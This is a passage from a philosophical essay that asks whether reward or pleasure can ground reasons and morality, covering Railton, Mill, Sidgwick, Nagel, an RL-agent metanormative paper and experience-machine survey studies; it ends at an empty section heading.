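Korsgaard also argues that a Humean has trouble explaining how anyone could break the instrumental principle. Suppose a man sets out to have a bad tooth pulled but runs away at the dentist's door. If his end is whatever he wants most at that moment, then his end at the door was to avoid the dentist, and running away achieved it. On this view he can get the facts wrong, but he can't knowingly fail to pursue his end, so the principle gives him no guidance. To say that he ought to have gone in, we have to suppose that his decision has some authority over him that his fear lacks. Korsgaard concludes that unless other principles direct us to adopt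 certain ends, nothing requires us to take the means to the ends we have.

A Humean could give up the claim to authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility that coherence is only a standard of proper functioning, which need not give anyone a reason to meet it. A man who runs from the dentist would then be working badly, like a clock that loses time. This position is consistent but helps the reward theorist very little, because the man at the stove ought to move his hand only in the sense that a clock ought to be right.

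### Pleasure as a reason, without desires as reasons

Heathwood explains pleasure as wanting to be having the experience one is having, so he might seem to have to accept desire-based reasons. If I choose chocolate ice cream over vanilla, my reason seems to be that I will enjoy it more. If enjoying it consists partly in wanting its taste, my reason seems to come from a desire.

Heathwood denies this because the desire that will make up my enjoyment is still in the future when I choose, and the usual arguments for desire-based theories apply only to present desires. Parfit imagined a smoker who doesn't care about his later life and wouldn't care however carefully he thought about it. If he gets cancer, he will want very badly not to have it. On Williams's view, that future desire gives him no reason to stop now, because no amount of deliberation would make it motivate him.

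The other ground is that a desire is only one part of an enjoyment, so the enjoyment of chocolate can give me a reason even if the desire it contains gives me none. Similarly, something must be true for us to know it, but if gaining knowledge is worthwhile, it doesn't follow that we have a reason to make things true. Heathwood says much the same about well-being, that people benefit from having something while they want it, and wanting it is only part of that. Richard Brandt's six-year-old son wanted to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster, but if he no longer wants this at fifty, the ride won't do him any good just because he once wanted it.

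If Heathwood is right, a hedonist can explain pleasure in terms of desire and still say that the smoker has a reason to stop, whatever he now wants. But she can say this only because she counts enjoyment as a good state and suffering as a bad one. Her "ought" then comes from the value of these states rather than from the agent's aims, and she still has to defend that value.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

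Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, tries to derive a person's good from their desires without adding a separate value. In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable, and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and situation, can imagine it all vividly, and never reasons badly about means. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place, so on this account clear liquids are good for Lonnie and milk isn't.

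Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, not what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. The two can differ, since Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information but Lonnie may need some badly. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus thinks they are. Those facts also explain Lonnie-Plus's opinion. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. If there is a one-in-five chance that a sample decays at a certain rate, an ideally informed physicist will put the chance at one in five, but the chance doesn't depend on what she thinks.

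These facts can shape what Lonnie wants even if he never discovers them. In Railton's story, he drinks the milk and feels worse. Later, still longing for something familiar, he buys 7-Up and starts to recover within hours. The next time he feels ill on a journey, he looks for 7-Up, and when he can't find it he tries a local lime soda or the fizzy mineral water he used to despise. Eventually he wants clear drinks whenever he feels like this and dislikes the thought of milk. Trial and error has moved his wants closer to his interests, although he may never have heard of dehydration.

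Railton thinks this shows that a person's good can explain things. He imagines another traveller, Tad, who has the same complaint but wants clear liquids from the start. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless because Tad's wants fitted his interests better. Being convinced that milk was good for him wouldn't have helped Lonnie.

Lonnie's learning is much like the monkeys' learning about juice, since an unexpectedly good result strengthens the tendency that led to it. On this account, though, Lonnie learns what is good for him from feeling better, but feeling better need not be the whole of his good. It is also an unreliable guide. Soda relieves dehydration within hours, but a cigarette is pleasant within seconds and may take thirty years to cause cancer, so a smoker's wants can move steadily away from his interests.

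Railton's account helps with the addicts. If fully informed, the man with the burn would surely still want the pain to stop, but an addict would probably want to be free of the urge to search the floor. A reward theorist can use this to explain why the burnt man desires something good for him and the addict doesn't, even though both desires are strong.

But she can't assume that everything on the list will be a reward state. The woman at the bedside might know everything she will lose by spending her evenings there and still want herself to go. Railton also admits that some people may be made in such a way that cruel or philistine things are part of their good. He would call these things morally or aesthetically bad, without denying that they are good for those people.

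It is less clear how the method works for things we want for their own sake. Lonnie already wanted to feel better, and information corrected his choice of means. If two fully informed people want different things for their own sake, neither has made a mistake that more information would correct. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) focuses on intrinsic interests and argues that the analysis can hardly achieve all its goals.

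Another question is why Lonnie should listen to Lonnie-Plus. Railton says that if you became vividly convinced that you wouldn't want yourself to want something once you knew all the facts, you would normally feel this as a point against pursuing it. He adds that this reaction may be "merely psychological" and not required by reason or logic. So the account identifies what is good for Lonnie and predicts that he will usually care about it, but it doesn't show that he would be wrong to ignore it.

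### Pleasure as the best explanation

In *Hedonism as the Explanation of Value*, Brax (2009) builds a similar theory around pleasure. He thinks that goodness *is* pleasantness, and that we should accept this for the same reason we accept that water is H2O, because it explains what we already believe. Desires grow stronger when acting on them makes us happy, so we come to value friends, music and knowledge for their own sake. Brax thinks the resulting beliefs about intrinsic value are mostly false, but that pleasure explains why we hold them. Our belief that pleasure is good has a better source, since pleasure itself causes it. Railton sketched a hedonist theory of this kind in 1989, though he didn't find it plausible.

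This makes Brax's hedonism something that psychologists could help to confirm or refute. But Brax sees that, even if pleasure explains all our beliefs about value, someone could conclude that nothing is really valuable, or that pleasure only detects value in other things. He prefers to identify value with pleasure, because what is true of pleasure is close enough to what we believe about value. A critic can reasonably ask why an explanation that discredits our belief in the value of friendship should not also discredit our belief in the value of pleasure.

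Brax's theory also doesn't supply an "ought", and he says he isn't committed to hedonism about right action. He even allows that pleasure might have motivated no one and still been good. A person unmoved by pleasure would then have something good available to her that served none of her aims. The goodness of pleasure and the agent's own aims are separate sources of reasons, and Brax's explanation is about the first.

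### A reward function and the call to maximise it

In reinforcement learning, researchers can write an agent's aim as a reward function. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask what it would mean to call such an agent's actions good or right. For the sake of argument, they treat the reward function as the agent's self-interest. An action is then good for the agent if its reward is positive and bad if its reward is negative. An action is right for the agent if it belongs to the optimal policy, the way of behaving that earns the most reward overall.

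Suppose a robot can stay where it is and get a reward of 1, or climb a ramp and get a reward of −1 for the climb and then 5 at the top. If it counts the later reward at nine tenths of its size, climbing is worth 3.5 (−1 + 0.9 × 5), compared with 1 for staying. The first step up the ramp is therefore the right thing for the robot to do, even though that step is bad for it taken by itself.

Knoks and Slavkovik say that the standard comes from the reward function "together with the implicit call to maximize". The "ought" depends on that call. If the call were to *minimise* reward, the robot ought to stay where it is, even with the same numbers. The numbers determine which action gets more reward, but someone has to add the assumption that more is better. This assumption is a harmless convention in engineering, but a philosopher who wants to base value on reward has to justify it.

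Any reward function, however bizarre, produces a standard in this way. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a toy problem in which a machine doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. In one of the two possible situations, killing three people earns a reward of 3 under what the machine's designers call the "true" ethical reward function. By that standard, killing them is morally right. Knoks and Slavkovik call this moral theory very odd, but nothing in the mathematics rules it out. They treat morality as a separate domain that needs its own reward function, since what is best for an agent may be morally wrong.

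It is also unclear whose aim a reward function describes. Training an agent with rewards doesn't guarantee that it will want reward, as the agent that ran past the coin showed. If an agent wants something else, maximising the function may serve its designers' aims and not its own.

### Etiquette and shmagents

Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, showed in 1972 that a standard can apply to people without giving them a reason to follow it. Etiquette at the time called for a third-person reply to a third-person invitation. The rule still applied to a man who thought it was silly, so he answered incorrectly if he wrote "Thanks, I'd love to come." But he might have had no reason to care.

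Kant thought that moral requirements differ from all others because they bind us regardless of what we want. Foot replied that etiquette also applies to us regardless of what we want, so this can't be what gives morality its special authority. She suggested that people have reason to be moral if they care about things like justice and the relief of suffering, and that someone who cares about none of this may be wicked without being irrational. She later abandoned this view, but anyone who thinks morality has a special authority still has to explain what sets it apart from etiquette.

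Railton accepts something similar. He imagines Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it benefits him, admitting that his attitude is unjust and then asking, "But what is that to me?" The knave understands justice and can tell just people from unjust ones, but he doesn't want what justice would bring. A hedonist would get the same reply from someone who agreed that his neighbour's pain was bad by the hedonist standard but didn't care about it.

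Korsgaard and others look to what it takes to be an agent, hoping to find a standard that nobody can dismiss. A person who moves chess pieces around with no interest in checkmate isn't really playing chess. Similarly, perhaps someone who doesn't care about a certain aim isn't really acting, and if so, everyone who acts is already subject to the standard that aim sets. A reward theorist might make the same argument about pleasure, or about whatever an agent's learning system treats as a success.

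In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch objected that someone could happily be a "shmagent", a being who does things much as agents do but lacks the aim that makes someone an agent. If you tell him that he isn't performing real actions, he can ask why he should want to. To answer, you need a reason to be an agent, and you can't get that from the definition of agency.

Defenders reply that nobody can ask this question from outside agency, because asking for a reason is already something an agent does. People can quit chess or ignore etiquette, but they can't stop being agents except by dying or losing their minds. Enoch answers that being unable to escape a game doesn't give you a reason to win it. If kidnappers forced you to play chess for the rest of your life, you might still see nothing worthwhile in checkmate. The man at the stove can't escape wanting his pain to stop, and most of us think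 he is right to want that. But we think so because of the pain, since we wouldn't say an addict is right to want his drug just because he can't escape the craving.

### Whose aims?

An agent's aims supply a limited kind of "ought". The man wants his pain to stop and has no competing aim, so by the standard of his own aim he ought to move his hand. Railton's account improves that standard by correcting for ignorance, so that it favours clear liquids for Lonnie. To say that the man would be making a mistake if he did not want his pain to stop, we need a claim about which aims are worth having.

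Reward has no special place in an "ought" that comes from an agent's aims. If the woman wants her friend not to be alone, and the last train leaves at six, she ought to catch it, even if she won't enjoy the evening. Likewise, the alien who never learned anything from reward wants to reach her dying friend, so she ought to set off in time. A reward theorist can't reply that these aims count only if they lead to pleasure, because the theorist would then be judging aims by a value that wasn't derived from anyone's aims.

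The bystander at the stove may have no desire that turning off the burner would satisfy. If that would still be true after he thought carefully about every fact, including exactly how the burn feels, desire-based theories imply that he has no reason to help. Schroeder hopes that some reasons hold for everyone because almost any desire would support them. This is plausible for reasons to have true beliefs, which are useful whatever you want. It is much less plausible that everyone has a desire that cooling a stranger's hand would help satisfy.

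## If reward is good for the one who has it, why is it morally good?

The man at the stove has a reason to stop his pain, because it is his and he wants it to end. The pain isn't a bystander's, and he may feel nothing when he looks at the burn, so something else must give him a reason to turn off the burner.

The argument from reward moves here from the claim that reward states are good for the agent who has them (step 2) to the claim that they are good no matter who has them (step 3). The move is easy to miss because both steps use the word "good". A win at chess, for example, may be good only for the winner.

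### Hume on moral approval

Hume thought that people come to care about strangers' pleasures through a feeling. *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense* argues that to find a character virtuous is simply to feel a particular kind of pleasure in contemplating it. A good wine also gives pleasure, but not the kind that leads us to call something virtuous. That kind arises only when we consider a character "without reference to our particular interest". We can therefore respect an enemy's good qualities even when they harm us, much as someone with a fine ear can admit that an enemy sings well.

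Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, traces this pleasure to sympathy, which passes feelings between people as motion passes between strings wound to the same tension. On his account, when we see the signs of a feeling, we think of the feeling, and the thought becomes so lively that it turns into the feeling. Hume says that watching people lay out bandages and heat the irons for an operation would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun. In the same way, someone who sees a neighbour turn off the burner shares a little of the burnt man's relief, and so takes pleasure in the neighbour's kindness.

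We sympathize more with friends than with strangers, yet we approve of the same qualities in China as in England. Hume argues that we correct for our position. If we each judged people only from our own position, we would constantly contradict one another, so we "fix on some steady and general points of view" and consider how a person's character affects those around him. A diligent servant may stir warmer feelings in his master than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, but the master doesn't conclude that the servant is the better man, because he knows he would admire Brutus more if he had met him.

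This explains well how creatures moved by pleasure could come to make impartial judgments, but it does much less to justify those judgments. Hume admits that our passions often don't follow them. A badly planned house may displease a visitor, out of sympathy with its owner, though the visitor wouldn't give a shilling towards rebuilding it. The bystander could likewise disapprove of leaving people to burn and still stay in his chair. Hume thinks we take up the general point of view because we couldn't otherwise talk to one another on reasonable terms. That gives the bystander a reason to use moral words as other people do, but not obviously a reason to help the people in the fire.

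Klaudat (2018), in *Hume on pleasure and value and the Kantian challenge*, explains that Kant objected to using feelings either to tell virtue from vice or to justify moral requirements, which he thought bind us whatever we feel. Kant also argued that anyone who chooses by expected pleasure can compare his options only by how much pleasure they offer. Such a man might turn away a beggar he usually enjoys helping because he has just enough money for the theatre. Klaudat replies on Hume's behalf that moral pleasure is a distinctive taste for character traits, and that we can't simply weigh it against the pleasure of a night at the theatre. But someone who lacks this taste can still ask why it should govern him.

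Erwin (2008), in *Morality with Humean foundations*, sees the same tension between Hume's appeal to attitudes and the common belief that moral requirements apply to us whatever our attitudes are. Erwin thinks a Humean can resolve it, but only sketches the justification.

### Mill's proof

Mill tried to get from each person's happiness to everyone's by argument. By happiness he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, grants that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary sense, but Mill also speaks of a "larger meaning of the word proof", which covers any considerations that could persuade a reasonable person. His argument has three steps:

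1. People desire their own happiness, and this is the only possible evidence that happiness is desirable. So each person's happiness is a good to that person.
2. The general happiness is therefore a good to "the aggregate of all persons".
3. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and its parts. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and we should judge all conduct by whether it promotes happiness.

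Step 1 faces the objection that "desirable" doesn't work like "visible", because people can desire what isn't worth desiring. Mill can avoid this objection if he means only that desire is *evidence* of value. Evidence can mislead, as it does with the addicts on the floor, but he may be right that we have nothing else to start from.

Step 2 is harder to defend. *J. S. Mill's “Proof” Of The Principle Of Utility* describes the standard charge that Mill commits the fallacy of composition by assuming that what is true of each part is true of the whole. Each runner in a race has a reason to want her own victory, but it doesn't follow that the runners together have a reason to want everyone to win. Mill explained in a letter of 1868 that he meant that if A's happiness is a good, and B's is, and C's is, then their sum must be a good, not that one person's happiness is a good to every other person.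 That avoids the fallacy, but it replaces "a good to A" with "a good", and a critic of step 2 will ask what justifies the change.

In defending step 3, Mill admits that people come to want some things for their own sake that they first wanted as means. A miser first wants money for what it will buy, but comes to want it more than anything he could buy. Mill says money has become *part* of the miser's happiness, and that virtue can become part of a good person's happiness in the same way. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) suggests not taking this entirely literally. On its reading, virtuous people really want pleasure, but they connect it so closely with virtue that they seem to want virtue for itself.

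That reading makes step 3 a form of psychological hedonism, and the experiments on empathy are evidence against it. If we take Mill literally instead, happiness includes whatever anyone wants for its own sake. Then the woman's wish for her friend's comfort is not a counterexample, but step 3 no longer shows that only pleasure is good.

Philosophers still disagree about how flawed Mill's proof is. Sayre-McCord (2009), in *Mill's “Proof” of the Principle of Utility*, offers a "more than half-hearted defense" of it. Millgram (2000), in *Mill's proof of the principle of utility*, finds the argument tight but "deeply incoherent", and attributes the incoherence to Mill's view that all practical reasoning is about means to ends.

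The most charitable reconstruction of the first two steps probably goes like this:

1. People's desire for their own happiness is evidence that it is good.
2. What makes it good doesn't depend on whose happiness it is.
3. So anyone's happiness is good, and the more there is, the better.

This is a respectable argument, but Mill never states line 2, and an egoist would deny it.

### Sidgwick's conflict

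Sidgwick was a utilitarian, but he came to think that no argument could force a careful egoist to accept line 2. In a passage that Rachels quotes, he distinguishes two claims an egoist might make. If the egoist claims that his happiness is good "from the point of view of the Universe", we can reply that from that point of view it matters no more than anyone else's equal happiness. But he may say only that *he* ought to pursue his own happiness, and he can add that other people ought to pursue theirs. He can say this without contradicting himself or claiming to be special.

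Sidgwick found it self-evident that he should aim at the good of everyone. He also thought that the distinction between one person and another is "real and fundamental", so each person has a special concern with how his own life goes. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he concluded that both principles are reasonable and that they may conflict. If a God ensured that doing one's duty was always in one's own interest, a person could follow both, but Sidgwick didn't think ethics alone could establish that such a God exists.

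Rachels calls the range of positions between egoism and complete impartiality the Spectrum. Suppose you have a headache and one painkiller, and a stranger has a headache that is, say, twice as bad.

| Position | How much you may favour yourself | What you do |
|---|---|---|
| Egoism | The stranger's pain gives you no reason | Keep the pill |
| Modified egoism | Your pain counts fifty times as much | Keep the pill |
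| Modified benevolence | Your pain counts one and a half times as much | Give it away |
| Agent-neutrality | Both pains count equally | Give it away |

Step 3 of the argument from reward is only the claim that the stranger's pain gives you *some* reason to respond, so it rules out egoism but nothing else in the table. Utilitarianism requires the much stronger claim of agent-neutrality.

Rachels defends agent-neutrality partly by arguing that nobody has given a good reason for favouring oneself. Calling self-interest "rational" may mean only that it is prudent. The separateness of persons isn't a good reason either, because the sexes are separate too, and that doesn't make it unreasonable for a man to make sacrifices that don't benefit men.

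The comparison isn't quite fair to Sidgwick, since a man feels his own burns but not other people's. Rachels can reply that this difference explains why the man at the stove *minds* his own pain more than a stranger's, but doesn't by itself show that he has more *reason* to stop it.

Korsgaard has a more direct argument against egoism, which she takes from Nagel's early work. If someone were tormenting you, you would resent it as well as dislike it. You would think he was obliged to stop just because you are a human being. So if you were the tormentor, your victim's humanity would oblige you to stop too. Rachels replies that an egoist could instead think his tormentor should stop because the victim is *him*.

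### Is pain bad whoever has it?

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel concedes that no general argument about reasons can show that what is bad for someone is simply bad, so he looks at pain itself. A man in severe pain, he says, has a reason to be given morphine because the pain is awful, not because it is his. The man could feel how bad it was even if he had lost all idea of himself as one person among others. He wants to be rid of the pain, and he needn't think about whose it is to want that.

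Rachels accepts Nagel's conclusion but not this argument for it. An egoist can agree that the pain would still seem dreadful to someone who had lost the idea of himself. Such a person just wouldn't know *whom* it was dreadful for. Rachels proposes an argument that starts from the same observation:

1. Our most basic evidence that pain is bad is the experience of having it.
2. What seems bad to someone in pain is *this pain*, not the fact that it is his.
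3. So his reason to end it is that something bad would stop.
4. It would stop just as much if someone else ended it.
5. So other people have a reason to end it too.

The weak point is the step from line 2 to line 3, because a thought can leave out something that its truth depends on. A woman who looks out the window and thinks "it's raining" may not be thinking about any particular town, but whether her thought is true depends on the weather in hers. Similarly, the man's thought that this is bad could be true only for him, even if he isn't thinking about himself.

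Rachels could reply that her rain doesn't matter to people elsewhere because they stay dry. The egoist needs a similar explanation of why one person's pain doesn't matter to others. He will say that they don't feel it, and Rachels will again ask why that should affect their reasons. The argument therefore makes egoism look less natural, but a stubborn egoist can resist it.

### Rawlette's three arguments

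Rawlette's analytic hedonism defines intrinsic goodness as a felt quality. She gives three arguments that this view supports concern for everyone, although it could seem to suit an egoist because each person feels only his own pleasures.

Her appeal to how pain feels resembles Nagel's. She says that when she is in pain, she feels that anyone who can help ought to, other things being equal, and not that its badness is a reason only for her. Many people would recognise this feeling, but it isn't very good evidence. A child losing a board game may feel that everyone ought to let him win. Newborn babies presumably feel pain without any idea of what other people ought to do, so the idea that others ought to help seems to be a thought about the pain and not part of the feeling.

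Rawlette also argues that the badness of pain doesn't refer to any particular action or agent. We learn only later that actions can cause or prevent pain, whether they are our own or other people's. But if the feeling refers to nobody, we can't learn from it alone that everyone ought to help, so this argument fits badly with her appeal to how pain feels. It also doesn't show that people who can prevent pain have a reason to. A stranger could save a chess player from losing by distracting his opponent, but being able to do so gives the stranger no reason to. Rawlette could answer that a lost game is bad only for the loser, whereas pain is simply bad. But that distinction follows from her definition of badness, so the argument can't persuade anyone who doubts the definition.

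Her third argument, about personal identity, draws on Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the view she favours, someone remains the same person from year to year only because of links between his experiences, desires and beliefs, not because of a soul or any other separate thing. The man at the stove is joined only by such links to the person who will have a sore hand next week. Rawlette doubts that these links affect how much reason anyone has to prevent a pain. If they don't, and the man has a reason to spare himself next week's soreness, he has just as much reason to spare a stranger the same soreness.

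This is her best argument, because most egoists take concern for their own future for granted. An egoist could give up that concern and care only about his present pain, but few people could live that way. He could also reply that a link needn't be deep to matter. The woman's friendship consists of shared memories, affection and habit, and most people think it gives her a special reason to sit at this bedside rather than another. If so, similar links might give people a special reason to look after their own future selves. Rachels draws a more modest conclusion from the same view of persons, that nothing about being a person *supports* favouring oneself. That is easier to defend, but it allows that there may be some other reason to favour oneself.

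Most people are surer that the bystander has some reason to turn off the burner than they are of any premise in these arguments. That confidence may be the best ground for rejecting egoism, and a reward theorist is entitled to use it. But she would then be relying on a moral belief about a case, so she wouldn't have derived morality from facts about reward alone.

### The torturer's pleasure

If pleasure is good no matter who has it, then a torturer's pleasure is good, and everyone has some reason to want him to have it. Rawlette and Rachels both accept that this pleasure is good in itself. Something's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like internally, so two exactly similar pleasures must be equally valuable, even if one belongs to the worst tyrant in history.

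Suppose two torturers do the same thing to their victims, but one enjoys it and the other is bored. Leaving consequences aside, a hedonist has to say that the enjoyment makes things slightly better. Most people think it makes them worse. Hedonists usually answer that someone who enjoys cruelty will probably be cruel again, and that we are reacting to this. But if both torturers die that night, the enjoyment still seems to make things worse. A hedonist can say that our feelings are adapted to ordinary cases and don't adjust to invented ones. That may be right, but she should use this explanation carefully, since a critic can also explain away our belief that pain is bad.

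Adding pleasures together makes the problem worse. If a victim's agony has a value of −1,000 and each spectator in an arena gets a pleasure worth 1, the total is positive with 1,001 spectators. A hedonist can point out that the crowd could enjoy something harmless instead, and that a taste for such shows is dangerous. But she still has to say that the show is better than an empty arena if those are the only options and neither has further effects.

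Moore avoided this by holding that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, so cruelty with enjoyment could be worse than cruelty without it. A hedonist who accepts this must admit that value depends on more than how much pleasure and pain there is. Someone could go further and deny that the torturer's pleasure has any value, but a reward theorist who does so can no longer say that a pleasure is good just because it feels good.

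Hume judges characters rather than adding up pleasures, so he can condemn the torturer for the harm his character does to the people around him. But Hume counts a quality as a virtue if it is immediately agreeable to the person who has it, so the torturer's delight seems to count slightly in his favour even for Hume.

### From "good" to "ought to maximise"

Even if everyone's pleasure is equally good, it doesn't follow that everyone ought to produce as much of it as possible. Rachels remarks that buying Girl Scout cookies is good, although nobody is obliged to do it. A good act may not be a duty because it requires too much sacrifice, does too little good to matter, or there are other reasons against it.

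To get from "pleasure is impersonally good" to "everyone ought to maximise it", a utilitarian has to add maximising consequentialism, the premise that an act is right only if no other available act would bring about more good. Mill leaves this premise out when he says that if happiness is the sole end of action, it "necessarily follows" that happiness is the criterion of morality. Even in a sympathetic account of his proof, 1000-Word Philosophy says that getting from his principle to utilitarian morality would take more work. Knoks and Slavkovik's robot needed a similar addition, the call to maximise, and they gave morality a standard separate from self-interest.

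The philosopher W. D. Ross gave a counterexample to the premise in 1930. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it to help someone else would produce 1,001. The premise implies that you ought to break the promise, which Ross thought was plainly false. If the woman has promised to spend the evening with her friend, and two strangers in the next ward would together get very slightly more comfort from her company than her friend would, she surely doesn't act wrongly by going to her friend.

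Rawlette would say that following general rules, such as keeping promises, usually leads to better results than working out the consequences each time, because people predict badly, need to rely on one another, and care most about those close to them. That is often true, but it is a reason to keep promises as a means to the most happiness, so it depends on the assumption that we ought to aim for that.

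The premise is also very demanding. If the woman counts everyone's pleasure equally, once her friend has died she should probably spend her holiday money on strangers who need it more, and do the same every year. Rachels accepts something close to this, and says that being the best one can be should hardly be easy. But someone could agree that giving the money away would be best and still deny that going to the beach is wrong.

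## Do people care about anything besides their own reward states?

In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) describes a machine that could give you the pleasure of doing something without your actually doing it. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it seems to you that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose your experiences from a large library, and once you are inside you don't know that you are in a tank. If pleasure were all that mattered, it would make no difference that these experiences weren't real. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and he expects you to refuse.

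Nozick suggests several reasons not to plug into the experience machine, which would give us any experience we wanted. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. So he also imagines a transformation machine, which turns you into whoever you would like to be, and a result machine, which brings about in the world whatever you would have brought about. He thinks something would still be missing, because the machines would be living our lives for us.

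Philosophers have drawn at least three conclusions from this story:

- People want things other than pleasure for their own sake.
- Well-being consists of more than pleasure, so a life can go badly for someone who enjoys all of it.
- Things other than pleasure have value, whether or not they make anyone's life go better.

Psychological hedonism, hedonism about well-being and ethical hedonism are easy to confuse because all three seem to support choosing the machine. But if the woman at the bedside turns the machine down because her friend would be alone, her choice is evidence about what she wants. It doesn't show that the machine would be bad for her, and she may believe that she is giving up a better life for her friend's sake.

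To get from what people want to what is good for them takes an argument. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out the best version they know, which goes roughly like this:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life outside it.
2. Nearly all reasonable people say they would prefer reality, even when they ignore their responsibilities to others.
3. The best explanation is that they care about reality for its own sake.
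4. The best explanation of *that* is that contact with reality is good for them in itself.
5. So well-being is more than pleasure.

Surveys can support or undermine line 3, which is about what people want. Line 4 is a bridge principle from what people want to what is valuable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't is wrong. Calling line 4 the best explanation is a weaker claim than calling it a deduction, but it requires a comparison with other explanations.

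Nozick himself didn't want to rely on desire. He wrote in 1989 that a connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. If he is right, someone who wants to plug into the experience machine is making a mistake. This conflicts with any theory that equates well-being with getting what you want, because such a theory implies that people who want to plug in would be better off inside.

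### Would people really refuse?

Most people refuse Nozick's original offer. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reports that Dan Weijers put it to 79 people and only 16% would plug in. But the reasons people gave for refusing weren't always the ones Nozick had in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% disliked the idea of climbing out every two years to choose new experiences, as the 1974 version requires.

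People also tend to prefer whatever they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) mentions an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. About half of them should have preferred the other gift, but only about 10% swapped when given the chance. Someone who turns down the experience machine may likewise prefer her current life because it is the one she already has.

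De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the experience machine thought experiment by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in the machine and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% wanted to leave when the story didn't describe their real lives, 13% when their real selves were in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when their real selves were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

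De Brigard concluded that people value the status quo, even if it is virtual. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports that each of his groups had only 24 students, so a single student changes a group's result by about four percentage points. Rowland adds that the reversed story doesn't remove the bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Leaving would also mean losing every friend the student had ever known. The results weaken the evidence that people want reality for its own sake, but they don't support psychological hedonism either, since someone who cared only about her own pleasure would presumably have chosen the life in Monaco.

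De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the experience machine. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to write a version of the thought experiment that favours neither side. A stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked 82 people what would be best for Boris, ignoring everyone else, and 54.5% chose the machine.

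The 54.5% figure is about 40 percentage points higher than the one for Nozick's version. Weijers later attributed 16 of those points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and only 12 to having Boris spend half his life in each place. With 82 people, 54.5% is also hard to distinguish from an even split.

Because Weijers asked what would be *best for* Boris, his results bear on well-being rather than on what people want. Rowland argues that the results don't support hedonism, because the machine offers Boris a far more enjoyable life. Someone could think that reality is good for him but that this much pleasure is worth more. De Brigard's results fit this view, since many more students were willing to leave the machine for a life in Monaco than for one in prison.

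Rowland therefore gave 81 people a version in which both of Boris's possible lives would be equally happy. Seventy-three, or 90%, chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study severely flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, since Rowland asked people to explain their choices and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is what Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem. If two lives are equally pleasant and one also includes contact with reality, even someone who is 99% sure of hedonism should choose that one, in case reality matters. But most of Rowland's participants said that reality matters in itself, which isn't what people say when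 they are hedging. So the study is fairly good evidence that most people don't believe hedonism about well-being, though they could be wrong.

In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that makes you feel wonderful but leaves your perception of the world alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29% of people accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. This suggests that many people who refuse the machine dislike losing touch with the world but don't object to easy pleasure, though a pill is also more familiar and less frightening than a tank. Nearly half still refused the pill. Some of them may want their happiness to fit their circumstances, as Nozick does when he says that we want a life that happiness is "a fitting response to".

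Weijers ran two more surveys in 2018, which he presented in workshop slides. He asked 140 Americans to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine that would make their lives vastly more enjoyable, and 42% thought accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% thought accepting would be best. In both versions, anyone who plugged in would seem to meet enhanced copies of the people they loved. Weijers infers that much of what people value in reality is their existing relationships. A hedonist could explain some of the difference, since life outside would be lonelier once everyone had gone. But many people apparently wanted their real relatives and not just the experience of them, or else couldn't follow the instruction to leave their families out of the decision.

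Philosophers don't seem to be much better than anyone else at judging the experience machine without bias. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2018) found evidence against the idea that expertise protects them. Some participants turned the machine down for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

*The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi, 2021) concludes from results like these that experience machines don't refute hedonism about well-being. That seems right if a refutation has to be conclusive. But this doesn't come close to showing that people care only about how their lives feel, and none of these surveys asked whether anything besides pleasure has value apart from anyone's well-being.

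### Phoebe's refusal

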